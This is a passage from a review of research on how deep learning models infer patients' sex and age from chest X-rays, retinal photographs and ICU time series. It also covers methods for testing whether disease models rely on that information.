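In *Assessing the Performance of Automated Prediction and Ranking of Patient Age*, MacPherson, Muthuswamy and colleagues (2022) used 1,660,060 scans from 955,142 patients, sick and healthy, at six English hospitals over 14 years. Unlike the Taiwanese group, they kept nearly all the scans, removing only side views and processed images. Their best result on 100,000 test scans was a mean absolute error of 2.78 years.

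This error is larger than 2.1 years but arguably better, because the British patients' ages varied much more (a standard deviation of 19.0 years, against 11.8 in the Taiwanese test set). If ages were roughly bell-shaped, always guessing the mean would give an error of about 15 years in the British data and about 9 in the Taiwanese. The British model's error is less than a fifth of its baseline, and the Taiwanese model's is slightly more than a fifth.

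The British result may be inflated. MacPherson and colleagues describe splitting the data into training and test sets by scan rather than by patient, and 266,574 of the patients had more than one scan. Many test patients probably had another X-ray in the training set, and a network that could identify them from the image could have reused the age it had learned.

The error in predicted age fell from 3.64 years with images of 224 × 224 pixels to 3.33 at 299 × 299 and 3.05 at 512 × 512. Increasing the size to 1,024 × 1,024 quadrupled the number of pixels but only reduced the error to 2.95 years. Averaging the predictions from all four sizes gave an error of 2.78 years. Most of the information about age therefore seems to lie in medium-sized structures rather than in fine texture.

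MacPherson and colleagues also trained the same network on sets ranging from 10,000 scans to well over a million. The error fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of scans, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 helped about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. They concluded that still larger datasets would not help much. The form of the prediction also made little difference. Errors were within 0.01 years of one another whether the network estimated age directly, chose among whole-number ages, or made a series of predictions about whether the patient was older than a given age.

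### Radiologists against the model

The same paper has the most informative comparison with people. Three radiologists each looked at pairs of X-rays from 200 patients, taken up to ten years apart. They estimated the patient's age in one image, then chose the image they thought was later or answered "not sure". The researchers used software to select scans with normal reports, so the differences within a pair should have come only from ageing.

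The three radiologists' age estimates were off by 11.84 years on average, and the best radiologist's by 10.86, compared with 3.53 for the model. The published figures imply that always guessing the average age would have given an error of about 14 years, only a little worse than the radiologists' error. This is understandable, since radiologists aren't trained to estimate age and normally know it already. According to Karargyris and colleagues, a 1985 study of four radiologists found that experience did not improve their estimates.

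The model was less accurate here than on the large test set and underestimated age by 2.23 years on average. A plausible reason is that it was trained on ordinary hospital patients, many of them ill, so people with normal X-rays looked young by comparison.

Ordering two images of the same person by age should be easier than estimating an age, because body shape and other individual features largely cancel out. The radiologists correctly ordered 67.1% of the pairs they attempted. MacPherson and colleagues calculated that the radiologists would have got about 60% right if they had estimated the two ages separately, with errors as large as the ones they made. So seeing the same person twice helped, but the radiologists could also skip the pairs they found hardest, and they skipped more than a quarter. If they had guessed at random on those, they would have got about 62% of all pairs right.

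The age model ordered 82.5% of all pairs correctly by estimating the age in each image and comparing the two estimates. A second network, trained to process both images together, ordered 85.5% correctly. Both networks, like the radiologists, did better when more years separated the images.

### Artificial ageing

MacPherson and colleagues built an image generator to see what their age model was using. One network generates an X-ray from a target age and a list of random numbers that represents the patient's identity. During training, a second network scores how realistic the image is, and the age model, with its weights frozen, estimates the age shown in the image for comparison with the target. After training, the researchers can vary the age from 15 to 95 while keeping the identity fixed, then subtract the youngest image from the oldest to see what changed.

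As the artificial patients aged, the aortic arch and mediastinum widened, the heart became wider and sat lower, the rib cage narrowed somewhat and shadows appeared at the tops of the lungs. The team's consultant radiologists agreed that these changes were typical of ageing. They had also expected the lungs to let less radiation through and the aorta to contain more calcium, but the generator produced neither change.

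Generated images avoid the main weakness of heat maps, but they may not show signs of ageing that the age model does not use, because the generator only has to produce images that the model predicts to be the target age. The age model worked at 299 × 299 pixels, which may be too coarse to show small flecks of calcium.

### When the predicted age is wrong

Some errors in predicted age come from wrong labels. In the NIH data, Gozes and Greenspan found a patient whose recorded age was 155 and whose age their network predicted as 40.5. More often, the label is right and the patient looks older or younger than they are. Karargyris and colleagues showed a radiologist six X-rays for which their network had been wrong by 14 years or more. In all six, the radiologist's guess erred in the same direction. For example, the network predicted that a 70-year-old was 50, and the radiologist guessed 30 to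 50 because the lungs were clear and the spine and shoulders showed no wear. Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that the network and the radiologist respond to some of the same signs.

If that is right, patients whose X-rays look older than their true age should have more disease. Mitsuyama and colleagues applied their model to 34,197 patients with known illnesses at two other hospitals. At the same true age, each extra year of predicted age was associated with 8% higher odds of interstitial lung disease (scarring and inflammation of lung tissue), 5% higher odds of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and 4% higher odds of hypertension. Five extra years would mean nearly 50% higher odds of interstitial lung disease. Most acute illnesses showed no such link, which makes sense if the model measures slow changes.

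Age estimates from chest X-rays may be useful to heart surgeons. *Deep learning-derived biological age from preoperative chest radiographs predicts mortality* (2026) examined 1,269 X-rays taken before heart procedures with a model called CXR-Age. Its developers first trained it to predict true age on more than 100,000 X-rays, then adjusted it to predict death in a cancer screening trial. Its "age" is therefore partly a risk score, so mean absolute error would not be a fair test of it.

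### Children's age

Children change so fast that a network can estimate their age from a chest X-ray to within months. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting pediatric age from chest X-rays using deep learning*, collected 121,119 normal X-rays of children up to 16 at one Shanghai hospital and trained separate networks for boys and girls. The error was 5.86 months for boys and 5.80 for girls, rising to 7.40 and 7.29 months at a second Shanghai hospital.

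Age predictions were off by an average of about 1.3 months for babies under one and about ten months for children over ten. The second hospital had relatively fewer very young children, which explains part of its larger error, but its errors were also somewhat larger within almost every age group. For boys aged three to six, for instance, the error rose from 4.97 months at the first hospital to 6.45 at the second.

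Li and colleagues hope that doctors could check children's growth using X-rays already taken for other reasons, instead of ordering an extra wrist X-ray. But they excluded children with growth disorders, so the study cannot show whether the network would recognise those disorders.

### Other datasets and other countries

Age errors are somewhat larger on the NIH dataset, which most of the early work used. Gozes and Greenspan trained one network to predict 14 diseases, sex, age and the patient's position. On 389 held-out patients, the AUC for sex was 0.996 and the age error was 4.24 years. The average AUC for the diseases was 0.80 whether or not the network also learned sex and age.

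Karargyris and colleagues' network predicted age to within four years for 67% of X-rays taken from behind and 59% of those taken from the front. Staff mostly take X-rays from the front when a patient is too ill to stand, so the gap may reflect illness as much as the angle. MacPherson and colleagues later reported an average error of 3.10 years on the NIH data, after further training on part of it. They also reported that 87.3% of their predictions were within four years, which is hard to reconcile with that average, because normally distributed errors of that average size would put only about 70% within four years.

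Tests on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data are more informative, and networks mostly predict sex very well in them. Ridley's *AI can predict patient demographics from chest x-rays* describes a network that radiologists in New York trained on 55,174 MIMIC-CXR images. Its AUC for sex was 0.994 on CheXpert and 0.997 on 100 X-rays from a hospital group in New York. Yi and colleagues' network, trained on American patients, had an AUC of 0.98 on 662 X-rays from China. Diagnostic Imaging's *Deep convolutional neural network can predict sex on chest X-ray* reports the lowest figures. Networks trained on either the Stanford or the NIH images reached 0.98 to 0.99 on their own dataset and at best 0.94 to 0.95 on the other.

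Bachina, Garin and colleagues, in *Lost in Translation*, ran the widest test in 2026. They trained separate networks to predict sex, age and race on CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the NIH data, then tested them on seven datasets from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam. For sex, the AUC was above 0.98 on the American data and above 0.90 on most of the foreign sets. For age, divided into five bands of about 20 years, it was above 0.80 on both. An AUC for age groups cannot be compared with an error in years.

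The race networks had AUCs above 0.82 on American patients, but their predictions abroad were far from the census figures. In India, Japan, China and Vietnam, for example, over 99% of people would count as "Asian" in a US census, but the networks predicted a far lower share. Bachina and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned something specific to the United States rather than a general physical marker. Sex and age look much more like general markers, although the AUC for sex dropped in some countries.

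| Study | Training images | Tested on | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gozes and Greenspan, 2019 | 104,266 | other NIH patients | AUC 0.996 | MAE 4.24 years |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert | other patients from the same dataset | AUC 1.00 | AUC 0.90 and 0.95 (older or younger than about 60) |
| Yang and colleagues, 2021 | 53,315 | healthy adults at the same hospital | AUC above 0.9999 | MAE 2.1 years |
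| Yi and colleagues, 2021 | about 78,000 | 662 X-rays from China | AUC 0.98 | AUC 0.91 (adult or child) |
| MacPherson and colleagues, 2022 | 1,460,060 | other scans from the same hospitals | – | MAE 2.78 years |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues, 2023 | 47,217 | healthy adults at a third institution | – | MAE 3.0 years |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | about 109,000 | children at a second hospital | – | MAE 7.3 to 7.4 months |
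| Bachina and colleagues, 2026 | three US datasets | seven datasets from abroad | AUC above 0.90 on most | AUC above 0.80 on most (five age bands) |

### Chest X-rays and retinal photographs compared

Neural networks predict sex more accurately from chest X-rays than from retinal images. The best retinal networks have an AUC of about 0.97, while chest X-ray networks usually exceed 0.99, at least in adults.

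Models predict age with an error of about three years from both retinal images and chest X-rays. The retinal error of 3.26 years in UK Biobank was nearly half of what guessing the mean age would have given, because the volunteers were all middle-aged or older. The best chest X-ray models had errors about a fifth of what guessing the mean would give. Retinal models come closer to chest X-ray models when the range of ages is wider. The Seoul group's retinal model had an R² of 0.92 in healthy people, though this may be slightly too high, compared with 0.94 for the British chest X-ray model in the test against radiologists.

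The cues are also much easier to name than those in the retina. An anatomist could have listed the breast shadow, the ossifying first rib and the widening aortic arch without a network, whereas eye doctors found the sex differences in the retina only after a network had shown that some existed. The evidence that networks depend on these chest features still comes mostly from heat maps and generated images. A more direct test would be to paint over the breast shadow and retrain the network, as the Seoul group did with the retinal vessels.

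People are poor at telling sex from retinal images and age from chest X-rays. After a short lesson, Dieck's volunteers sorted retinas by sex with 54% accuracy, and the British radiologists were hardly better at estimating age from X-rays than someone guessing the average. It is less clear how well radiologists can tell sex from a chest X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues call it difficult for humans but did not test anyone, and it should often be possible in adults when a breast shadow is visible.

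The gap between retinal images and chest X-rays is widest in foundation models. The retinal probes gave modest results, but *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 for sex on both CheXpert and the NIH data for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

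## Sex and age in ICU time series

Neural networks can also predict sex and age from ICU time series, which contain no images of the patient. Most of the evidence comes from a 2024 study by Liao and Voldman at MIT.

### Nine networks that forecast death or organ failure

Liao and Voldman used adult ICU stays of one to ten days, 38,766 from MIMIC-IV and 126,448 from eICU. Men made up 56.6% of the MIMIC-IV group, and the average age was 65. For each stay, the networks received 108 variables, but not the patient's sex, age, race or diagnoses.

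*A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation* (Liao and Voldman, 2023) describes the software that builds these tables. The software extracts 92 laboratory results and vital signs and 16 treatment variables, including mechanical ventilation, drugs that raise blood pressure, intravenous fluids, antibiotics, transfusions and continuous dialysis. It averages each measurement within the hour and fills in the many hours that have none. In MIMIC-IV, staff recorded heart rate about once an hour, but troponin T, a blood marker of heart damage, only once every 131 hours on average. Each treatment variable is 1 in the hours when the patient received the treatment and 0 otherwise.

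In the first stage of the 2024 study, Liao and Voldman trained networks on two forecasting tasks unrelated to sex or age. In the first task, the network used the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They left a six-hour gap after this window so that the network could not rely on signs that the patient was already dying. In the second task, the network predicted, at every hour of the stay, the SOFA score for organ failure 24 hours later. They trained the SOFA networks once on all patients and once on the 18,327 stays of patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They used three network designs for each of these three set-ups, which made nine networks.

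The networks forecast about as well as earlier ones. The AUC for death was 0.88 to 0.89. The SOFA forecasts had a root mean square error of about 1.5 points for all patients and 1.7 for those with sepsis. This measure gives large errors more weight than an MAE does. Liao and Voldman consider this accuracy reasonable because clinical guidelines typically use differences of about two points.

### What the probes recovered

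In the second stage, they trained two-layer probes on the activations from one of each network's last hidden layers to predict 18 facts about the patient: sex, age, race and 15 illnesses. Each fact had to have two possible values, so the age probes predicted whether the patient was at least 67, the median age, and the race probes covered only Black and white patients. As a control, they also trained classifiers directly on the raw time series.

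| Source of the prediction | Sex, MIMIC-IV | Sex, eICU | Age 67 or over, MIMIC-IV | Age 67 or over, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw time series | 0.857 | – | 0.876 | – |
| Networks that forecast death | 0.827–0.851 | 0.701–0.729 | 0.856–0.869 | 0.762–0.786 |
| Networks that forecast SOFA, all patients | 0.827–0.844 | 0.715–0.725 | 0.857–0.862 | 0.760–0.772 |
| Networks that forecast SOFA, sepsis patients | 0.823–0.831 | 0.654–0.668 | 0.845–0.853 | 0.722–0.735 |

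The figures are AUCs, and each range covers the three network designs. On MIMIC-IV, sex and age could be predicted almost as well from the networks' hidden layers as from the raw data, with AUCs at most 0.034 lower for sex and 0.031 lower for age across all tasks and designs.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.857 can still be wrong about many patients. If its scores were normally distributed with the same spread for men and women, the best cut-off would label about 78% of patients correctly, compared with 57% if every patient were labelled a man.

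The probes do not show that the forecasting networks learned to work out sex and age because this helped them forecast. In two of the three designs, the hidden layers had 256 or 512 numbers for each hour, compared with 108 inputs, so they were large enough to pass along whatever the inputs contained. A network may keep traces of sex simply because training did not push it to remove them. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same shape would help to separate the two explanations.

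The illnesses were often easier to predict than sex or age. The AUC from the raw series was 0.946 for severe liver disease and 0.923 for kidney disease. This is unsurprising because doctors diagnose both partly from blood tests.

### The fall at other hospitals

Liao and Voldman then ran the forecasting networks and probes together on eICU without further training. The AUC fell by 0.11 to 0.17 for sex and by 0.08 to 0.13 for age. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the lowest AUC, 0.654 for sex, corresponds to labelling about 61% of patients correctly, compared with 54% for always answering "man".

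The paper presents the eICU test as a success, noting that some AUCs changed by as little as 0.004 or 0.005. Those two changes match its results for diabetes, which the probes mostly predicted better on eICU than on MIMIC-IV. Predictions of sex and age were worse on eICU for all nine networks, and the AUC for sex fell the most of the seven attributes in the main comparison. So the signal exists outside Boston, but the MIMIC-IV figures overstate how strong it would be elsewhere.

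The 2023 paper suggests two explanations. Fifteen of the variables do not exist in eICU, so the software had to leave them empty. The two databases also differ in how many patients received each treatment, and a network trained in one hospital may have learned that hospital's treatment practices. A different mix of patients is probably not the reason, because the average age was 65.1 in MIMIC-IV and 63.9 in eICU, the spread of ages was nearly the same, and women made up 43% of patients in MIMIC-IV and 46% in eICU.

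The same paper shows that forecasts can lose less performance than this. One of its networks predicted death with an AUC of 0.869 on MIMIC-IV and 0.824 on eICU, a drop of less than 0.05. The probes may have lost more because both they and the forecasting network were trained on Boston data.

Liao and Voldman also tested the opposite direction, training on eICU. The AUCs for the various facts ranged from 0.697 to 0.878 on other eICU patients and from 0.692 to 0.884 on MIMIC-IV. These ranges cover all the facts together, so the AUC for sex or age could still have fallen. But the two ranges look much more alike than those in the first direction, perhaps because networks trained on data from 208 hospitals cannot rely on the practices of a single hospital.

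### The fusion test

Liao and Voldman looked for further evidence that the series already contains the static facts. If it does, giving a network those facts directly should not improve its forecasts. They tested this on the SOFA forecasts for sepsis patients, using one design, a temporal convolutional network, which slides small filters along the time axis. They added all 18 facts together with the raw inputs, after the convolutional layers, just before the output, or at several of these points.

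The root mean square error was 1.69 without the static facts. With them, it was 1.69 in three versions and 1.70 in the other two. Liao and Voldman also trained with a penalty on large weights, which shrinks any weight that does little to reduce the error. The weights in the layers that handled the static facts shrank by a factor of 100 to 10 million. Liao and Voldman conclude from both results that the time series already encodes the static facts.

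The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler one, that sex, age and the rest hardly matter for this forecast. An irrelevant variable, such as the last digit of each patient's phone number, would also have left the error at 1.69, and the penalty would have shrunk its weights too, even though blood tests can't reveal it. A patient's SOFA score tomorrow probably depends mostly on how the organs are doing today, and the networks already had that information.

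The probe results suggest that sex, at least, adds little useful information for forecasting SOFA. The probes recovered sex from this network's hidden layer with an AUC of only 0.823, so the recorded label contained a good deal of information that the representation lacked. If that information had been useful for the forecast, adding it should have reduced the error. A very small benefit is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the error without fusion ran from 1.65 to 1.74.

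A fusion test on the mortality forecasts would have been more demanding, since old age lowers a patient's chances of survival and the SOFA score does not include age. Research on other medical records suggests that whether fusion helps depends on the task. *General Demographic Foundation Models for Enhancing Predictive Performance Across Diseases and Populations* (2025) reports that learned embeddings of patient characteristics and diagnoses consistently improved predictions in earlier work.

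Many developers give the network patients' demographics as input, so it does not have to infer them from the time series. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) trains a death predictor on 17,883 MIMIC-IV stays, using static embeddings of diagnoses and demographics alongside the hourly data. Its fairness analysis covers gender, ethnicity and type of insurance. Age is not included, but one insurance category is Medicare, the US public programme that mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so insurance type roughly indicates age.

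### Signals from the body

Liao and Voldman put the question of what the networks relied on outside the scope of their study. Physiology is the obvious candidate. Among healthy adults, men have roughly 1.5 grams per decilitre more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, than women. They also have more creatinine, a waste product of muscle, because they have more muscle on average. With age, the arteries stiffen and systolic blood pressure tends to rise, while the kidneys filter less and the heart's maximum rate falls.

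Creatinine is particularly relevant because clinicians use it to calculate the SOFA score, with the same cut-offs for men and women. A network that forecasts SOFA therefore has to track a quantity that differs between the sexes. In intensive care, though, bleeding, transfusions, kidney failure and blood pressure drugs all change creatinine and other measurements that differ by sex, often by more than the usual difference between men and women. This may be one reason the AUC for sex stays well below 0.9 even with 108 variables.

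Some of the age signal probably comes from signs of illness. Heart failure and kidney disease are more common in older people, and probes could detect both in the networks' hidden layers. A probe can therefore use signs of kidney damage to help predict whether a patient is over 67.

Models can predict age from bedside monitor recordings alone. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Biosignal Fingerprinting*, trained a foundation model on 3.41 million pairs of ten-second recordings. Each pair consisted of an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, and a signal from an optical sensor that follows the pulse of blood through the skin. They froze the model and trained a separate predictor on its representations of recordings from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital. For patients up to 89, R² for age was 0.61. They also predicted sex better with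 this model than with any other model they tried.

These recordings contain no drug records, laboratory tests or information about how often staff took measurements. Liu and colleagues also rescaled each recording to the same average and spread, so the model could use only the shape and timing of the waves. The prediction is therefore hard to attribute to treatment records or measurement frequency, although drugs can change the waves themselves. Part of the success may come from the training method, which rewarded the model for giving similar representations to recordings of the same person and different ones to recordings of different people. This favours lasting traits such as sex and age.

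It is uncertain how much this explains about Liao and Voldman's networks. An hourly average heart rate contains none of the detail of an ECG wave, so networks trained on hourly tables must predict age from other information.

### Signals from care

The hourly tables also record treatments, which make up 16 of the 108 variables. If women and men, or young and old patients, receive different treatment for the same condition, a network can use the difference to predict sex or age. But treatments also depend on physiology, because doctors give transfusions to patients with low haemoglobin and dialysis to patients with failing kidneys. A network that relied heavily on the treatment columns might therefore be detecting physiology indirectly.

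How often staff take measurements is a subtler clue. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues counted measurements in the first 24 hours of intensive care for adults in MIMIC-III who had at least one arterial line, a thin tube in an artery for monitoring blood pressure (*Implicit Bias in Critical Care Data*, 2024). They estimated how many measurements each group would have received if the groups had been alike in SOFA score and other characteristics such as race.

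Older patients had their vital signs checked more often. Staff recorded temperature 9.7 times for patients aged 18 to 30, 10.3 times for those aged 31 to 45, 11.9 for those aged 46 to 65 and 12.2 for those over 65. Laboratory tests became steadily less frequent with age. Glasgow Coma Scale scores for consciousness did not vary with age. Men and women hardly differed, except that men had about one more temperature reading (12.2 against 11.3).

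Measurement frequency could therefore help a network predict age, but it probably helps little with sex. Even for age, the evidence is indirect, because Shi and colleagues did not try to predict anyone's age from the counts. The average counts for the youngest and oldest groups differed by 2.5 readings, which may be small compared with the differences among patients of the same age. The paper's title suggests bias, but doctors may have good reasons to watch a frail patient more closely than the SOFA score alone would justify.

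They did show that the counts help predict death. A model that used only the number of measurements and the hours without measurements predicted death within the next 12 hours with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a model that used the measured values and 0.86 for one that used both. Staff measure more often when they are worried about a patient, so a model can learn from how often they measure.

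Liao and Voldman's networks may have had only limited access to this kind of information. Their software can add a column beside each measurement to mark whether staff recorded the value or the software filled it in. The 2024 study had 108 inputs, the sum of the 92 measurements and 16 treatments, which suggests that they left these columns out. The filled-in values could still reveal some of this information. For example, if the software repeats the last result until the next one arrives, a long run of identical numbers shows that nobody repeated the test.

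The devices themselves can be a third source, at least for race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) distinguished Black from white eICU patients with an AUC of 0.74 using four vital signs. Readings from pulse oximeters, the clip-on oxygen sensors whose accuracy depends on skin colour, worked best. The frequency of the measurements alone gave an AUC of only 0.57.

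The most direct way to measure how much each group of inputs contributes to predicting sex and age would be to remove one group at a time and retrain the network, as the Seoul group did with retinal vessels. Training a network on only haemoglobin and creatinine, for instance, would show how much of the 0.857 for sex these two routine blood tests can account for.

### A contrary result from 2026

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Can we generate portable representations for clinical time series data using LLMs?*, found almost no information about sex in the same kind of data. To build representations that work in more than one hospital, they had a language model write a short summary of 48 hours of a patient's measurements, and a second model turn the summary into a list of numbers. They compared this method with several others, including plain hourly tables and TimesFM, a foundation model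 for all kinds of time series.

Ji and colleagues compared their method of summarizing ICU stays with other methods on 57,212 stays from MIMIC-IV, 32,216 from HiRID, a Swiss database, and 39,000 from a private dataset. As a privacy check, they tried to predict each patient's age and sex from the representations each method produced. The sex predictors gave the same answer for every patient, whichever representation they used. Age predictions based on the new method had errors similar to or higher than those based on the others. Ji and colleagues conclude that their summaries do not make demographic information easier to recover.

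The result for sex is hard to reconcile with the AUC of 0.857 that Liao and Voldman obtained from MIMIC-IV. One possible reason is that the variables differed, since Ji and colleagues used 60 for MIMIC-IV instead of 108. Another is that Ji and colleagues describe recall, precision and F1 as their measures for classification, which all depend on a cut-off, unlike the AUC. A classifier that scores every patient above the cut-off for "male" labels them all male, but its AUC can still be high if it gives men higher scores than women.

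With a signal as strong as the one in Liao and Voldman's data, a well-trained classifier should still not have given the same answer for every patient. The failure even on the plain hourly tables suggests a problem with the classifiers or the choice of variables, more than an absence of information about sex. If so, the experiment cannot show whether the summaries hide sex better than the tables do, because the classifiers failed on both.

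*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could predict recorded gender from a language model's internal representations of text from health records. The classifier was right 99.5% to 99.7% of the time when it used the average over all the words, and about 77% of the time when it used only the representation of the last word. Guessing would give 50%. The higher accuracy is unsurprising, since notes about patients are usually full of words such as "he", "she" and "Mrs". The gap between the two results shows that a classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on which part of a model it examines.

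### ICU data compared with images

Sex is much harder to predict from ICU time series than from images. The AUC was 0.857, compared with about 0.97 for the best retinal networks and more than 0.99 for chest X-rays of adults. The gap was larger in hospitals that supplied no training data, where sex classifiers for chest X-rays generally kept an AUC above 0.9 even in other countries, while the ICU probes fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 within the United States.

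The comparison is less clear for age because Liao and Voldman predicted only whether patients were 67 or older. Jabbour and colleagues made a similar prediction from chest X-rays, with a cutoff of about 60, and got AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95. The AUC of 0.876 for the ICU data is only somewhat lower.

An error in years would show the difference better, and we can estimate one by assuming that true and predicted ages both follow bell curves. An AUC of 0.876 for a split at the median then corresponds to an R² of about 0.62, close to the 0.61 that Liu and colleagues got from ten seconds of heart and pulse signals. Given the spread of ages in each dataset, the MAE would be about 8 years on MIMIC-IV and 10 to 12 years on eICU, compared with 13 on both for always guessing the average. These estimates are rough, and a network trained to predict age in years might do better than one trained on a single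 dividing line. They are still well above the errors of about three years that networks achieve with retinal photographs and chest X-rays.

Liao and Voldman acknowledge that all their patients were in American hospitals, and MIMIC-IV covers only one hospital. The Swiss patients in Ji and colleagues' study could have shown whether the signal exists under another health system, but the sex classifiers failed on them, as they did on the study's other patients.

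## Testing whether a disease model uses sex and age

Probes have predicted sex and age from the representations of models trained only on disease labels. A hospital would also want to know whether the disease scores depend on this information. Testing this requires other methods, which have given clearer results for sex than for age.

### How a probe works

Researchers probe a disease model by freezing its weights, running each image through it and saving the resulting representation. They then train a small classifier, often a weighted sum like the model's own last layer, to predict sex or age from the saved representations. They test this classifier on new patients.

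In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) probed three image models on 15,000 CheXpert patients. They averaged the representations of each patient's images and evaluated the probes with five-fold cross-validation, splitting the data by patient. For age, they used four bands (under 40, 40 to 60, 60 to 80, and 80 or older) and averaged the AUCs for separating each band from the others. They did the same for two of the models on NIH data.

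| Model | Learned from | Age, CheXpert | Sex, CheXpert | Age, NIH | Sex, NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | biomedical images and their captions | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| DINOv2 | everyday images | 0.85 | 0.98 | – | – |
| RAD-DINO | chest X-rays | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, so its figures may be somewhat higher than they would be at a new hospital. DINOv2 was trained on ordinary pictures, without X-rays or disease labels, yet a probe on its representations distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.98.

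### Why a successful probe does not show use

Glocker and colleagues had found the same thing in 2023. They applied one probe to several copies of the DenseNet-121 network. One was trained to detect 14 conditions in X-rays from all CheXpert patients in the training set, and another was trained on the same task using only the men. A third was trained to classify everyday photographs, and a fourth still had its random starting weights.

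The probe predicted sex with an AUC above 0.90 from each of the three trained copies. The copy trained only on men could not have learned to associate sex with disease, because its training data included no women, and the copy trained on photographs had no patient data in its training set. The results for race were similar. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.80 for the disease model, depending on the racial group, and 0.77 to 0.79 for the copy trained on photographs. It was 0.67 to 0.75 for the random copy, because even random calculations preserve some of the information in an image.

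A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of how a disease model reaches its answer. Glocker and colleagues compare probing to a diagnostic test that detects every true case but has an unknown false positive rate. The same caution applies to the probes of the ICU networks.

### Three other tests on chest X-ray models

Glocker and colleagues combined the probe with three further tests on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

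In the first, Glocker and colleagues rebalanced the test set. Earlier studies had found that chest X-ray models made different errors for different groups, but the groups also differed in age and in how common illness was. In CheXpert, for example, Black patients were five to eight years younger on average than white and Asian patients. The researchers resampled the test images, using some of them several times, until the racial groups were the same size and matched in age and disease rates.

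Before the rebalancing, the CheXpert model wrongly labelled 23% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays and 20% of white patients' as "no finding". On MIMIC-CXR, the rates were 25% and 19%. After the rebalancing, they were 20% for both groups on CheXpert, and 21% for Black patients and 20% for white patients on MIMIC-CXR, so most of the gap had come from the mix of patients. A model trained at the other hospital had produced almost the same gap, which supports this explanation. The gap in detecting pleural effusion remained, as the CheXpert model detected 71% of effusions in Black patients and 77% in white patients before the rebalancing, and 72% and 78% after it.

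On CheXpert, there was almost no gap between the sexes at first, and the model correctly cleared 79% of healthy X-rays in both women and men. After the rebalancing, the figures were 78% for women and 82% for men. But the rebalancing equalised the racial groups, not the sexes, so this is not a proper test of whether the model uses sex.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) is a newer, much larger comparison with less reassuring results. It covers 117 chest X-ray models and compares patients within the same hospital, and in some analyses also within the same age group and type of X-ray view. No model's AUC differed significantly by sex or race. But with one cut-off for everybody, false positive rates differed by sex in 101 to 107 of the models, depending on what the comparison held constant. They differed by race in 114 models when only the hospital was held constant,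 and in 88 when age and view were too. The mix of patients explains some of these gaps, but apparently not most of them.

Even a gap that remains after rebalancing does not prove that a model uses sex or race. For instance, doctors may have misdiagnosed one group more often, and rebalancing cannot correct wrong labels.

The second test was multitask training. Glocker and colleagues trained one backbone to predict disease, sex and race simultaneously, with a separate prediction layer for each. The disease predictions did not improve, although an improvement might be expected if sex helped the model detect disease. The AUC for effusion was 0.86 on CheXpert, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary model, and 0.90 for both models on MIMIC-CXR.

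Glocker and colleagues report that the ordinary model's representation contained less information about patients' sex than the multitask model's. Probes on it predicted sex with an AUC about 0.07 lower than the multitask model did, and race about 0.17 lower. This is their answer to the possible objection that the ordinary model had already worked out each patient's sex and so gained nothing from being told.

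On CheXpert, the multitask model wrongly called 23% of women's abnormal X-rays healthy, compared with 18% of men's, while the ordinary model's rate was 20% for both. The AUCs don't show this difference. Training on the sex labels seems to have made the disease scores depend slightly on sex without improving how well they rank patients.

For the third test, Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points is most spread out. Here each point is an X-ray, which DenseNet-121 describes with 1,024 numbers that serve as its coordinates in a 1,024-dimensional space. They plotted 3,000 patients along the four main directions, coloured by disease, sex, race and age.

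In the ordinary disease model, the first direction separated sick patients from healthy ones. Men and women were spread almost identically along all four directions, and their disease scores did not differ significantly. The results for race were mixed, and the effusion scores of Black patients differed from those of white and Asian patients. In the multitask model, patients were separated by sex along the first direction, by disease along the second, and by race mostly along the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles, so a change along one does not change the position along the others. Glocker and colleagues take this as a sign that sex, race and disease are largely separate in the model, though they warn that a visual check can miss weak links.

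For age, by contrast, the ordinary model clustered younger patients together on the "no finding" side. Young people are healthier on average, so this test could not separate age from disease.

Results may also differ for foundation models. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same kind of test to the features of one such model and found significant differences in 10 of 12 comparisons between sex and race groups.

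### Erasing sex or age from a representation

A more direct test is to delete the information and see whether the disease predictions get worse. Suppose that z is the representation of one image and w is the direction that predicts the attribute. A common choice for w is the average representation of women minus that of men. Erasure subtracts the part of z that lies along w:

z′ = z − (z·w / w·w) w,

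where z·w means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. If z = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then z·w is 3 and w·w is 1, so the formula subtracts 3 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 4). The first number is gone and the second is untouched.

Erasing an attribute such as sex tests whether the disease layer uses it. In the earlier example, a woman's X-ray is at (3, 1) and a man's is at (1, 3). The direction from the man to the woman is w = (2, −2), and erasing it moves both X-rays to (2, 2), so no probe can tell them apart. The disease layer, which adds the two numbers, still gives both a score of 4, so it was not using sex. With a real model, researchers erase the attribute from every representation, retrain the disease layer and measure how much its AUC falls.

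Kim and colleagues did this for 24 patient characteristics and ten X-ray findings in six models, using 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR. Erasing sex lowered AUC by less than 0.001 on average, although probes had predicted sex with an AUC of 0.942. Erasing age lowered AUC by 0.012, and erasing heart failure caused the largest drop, 0.018.

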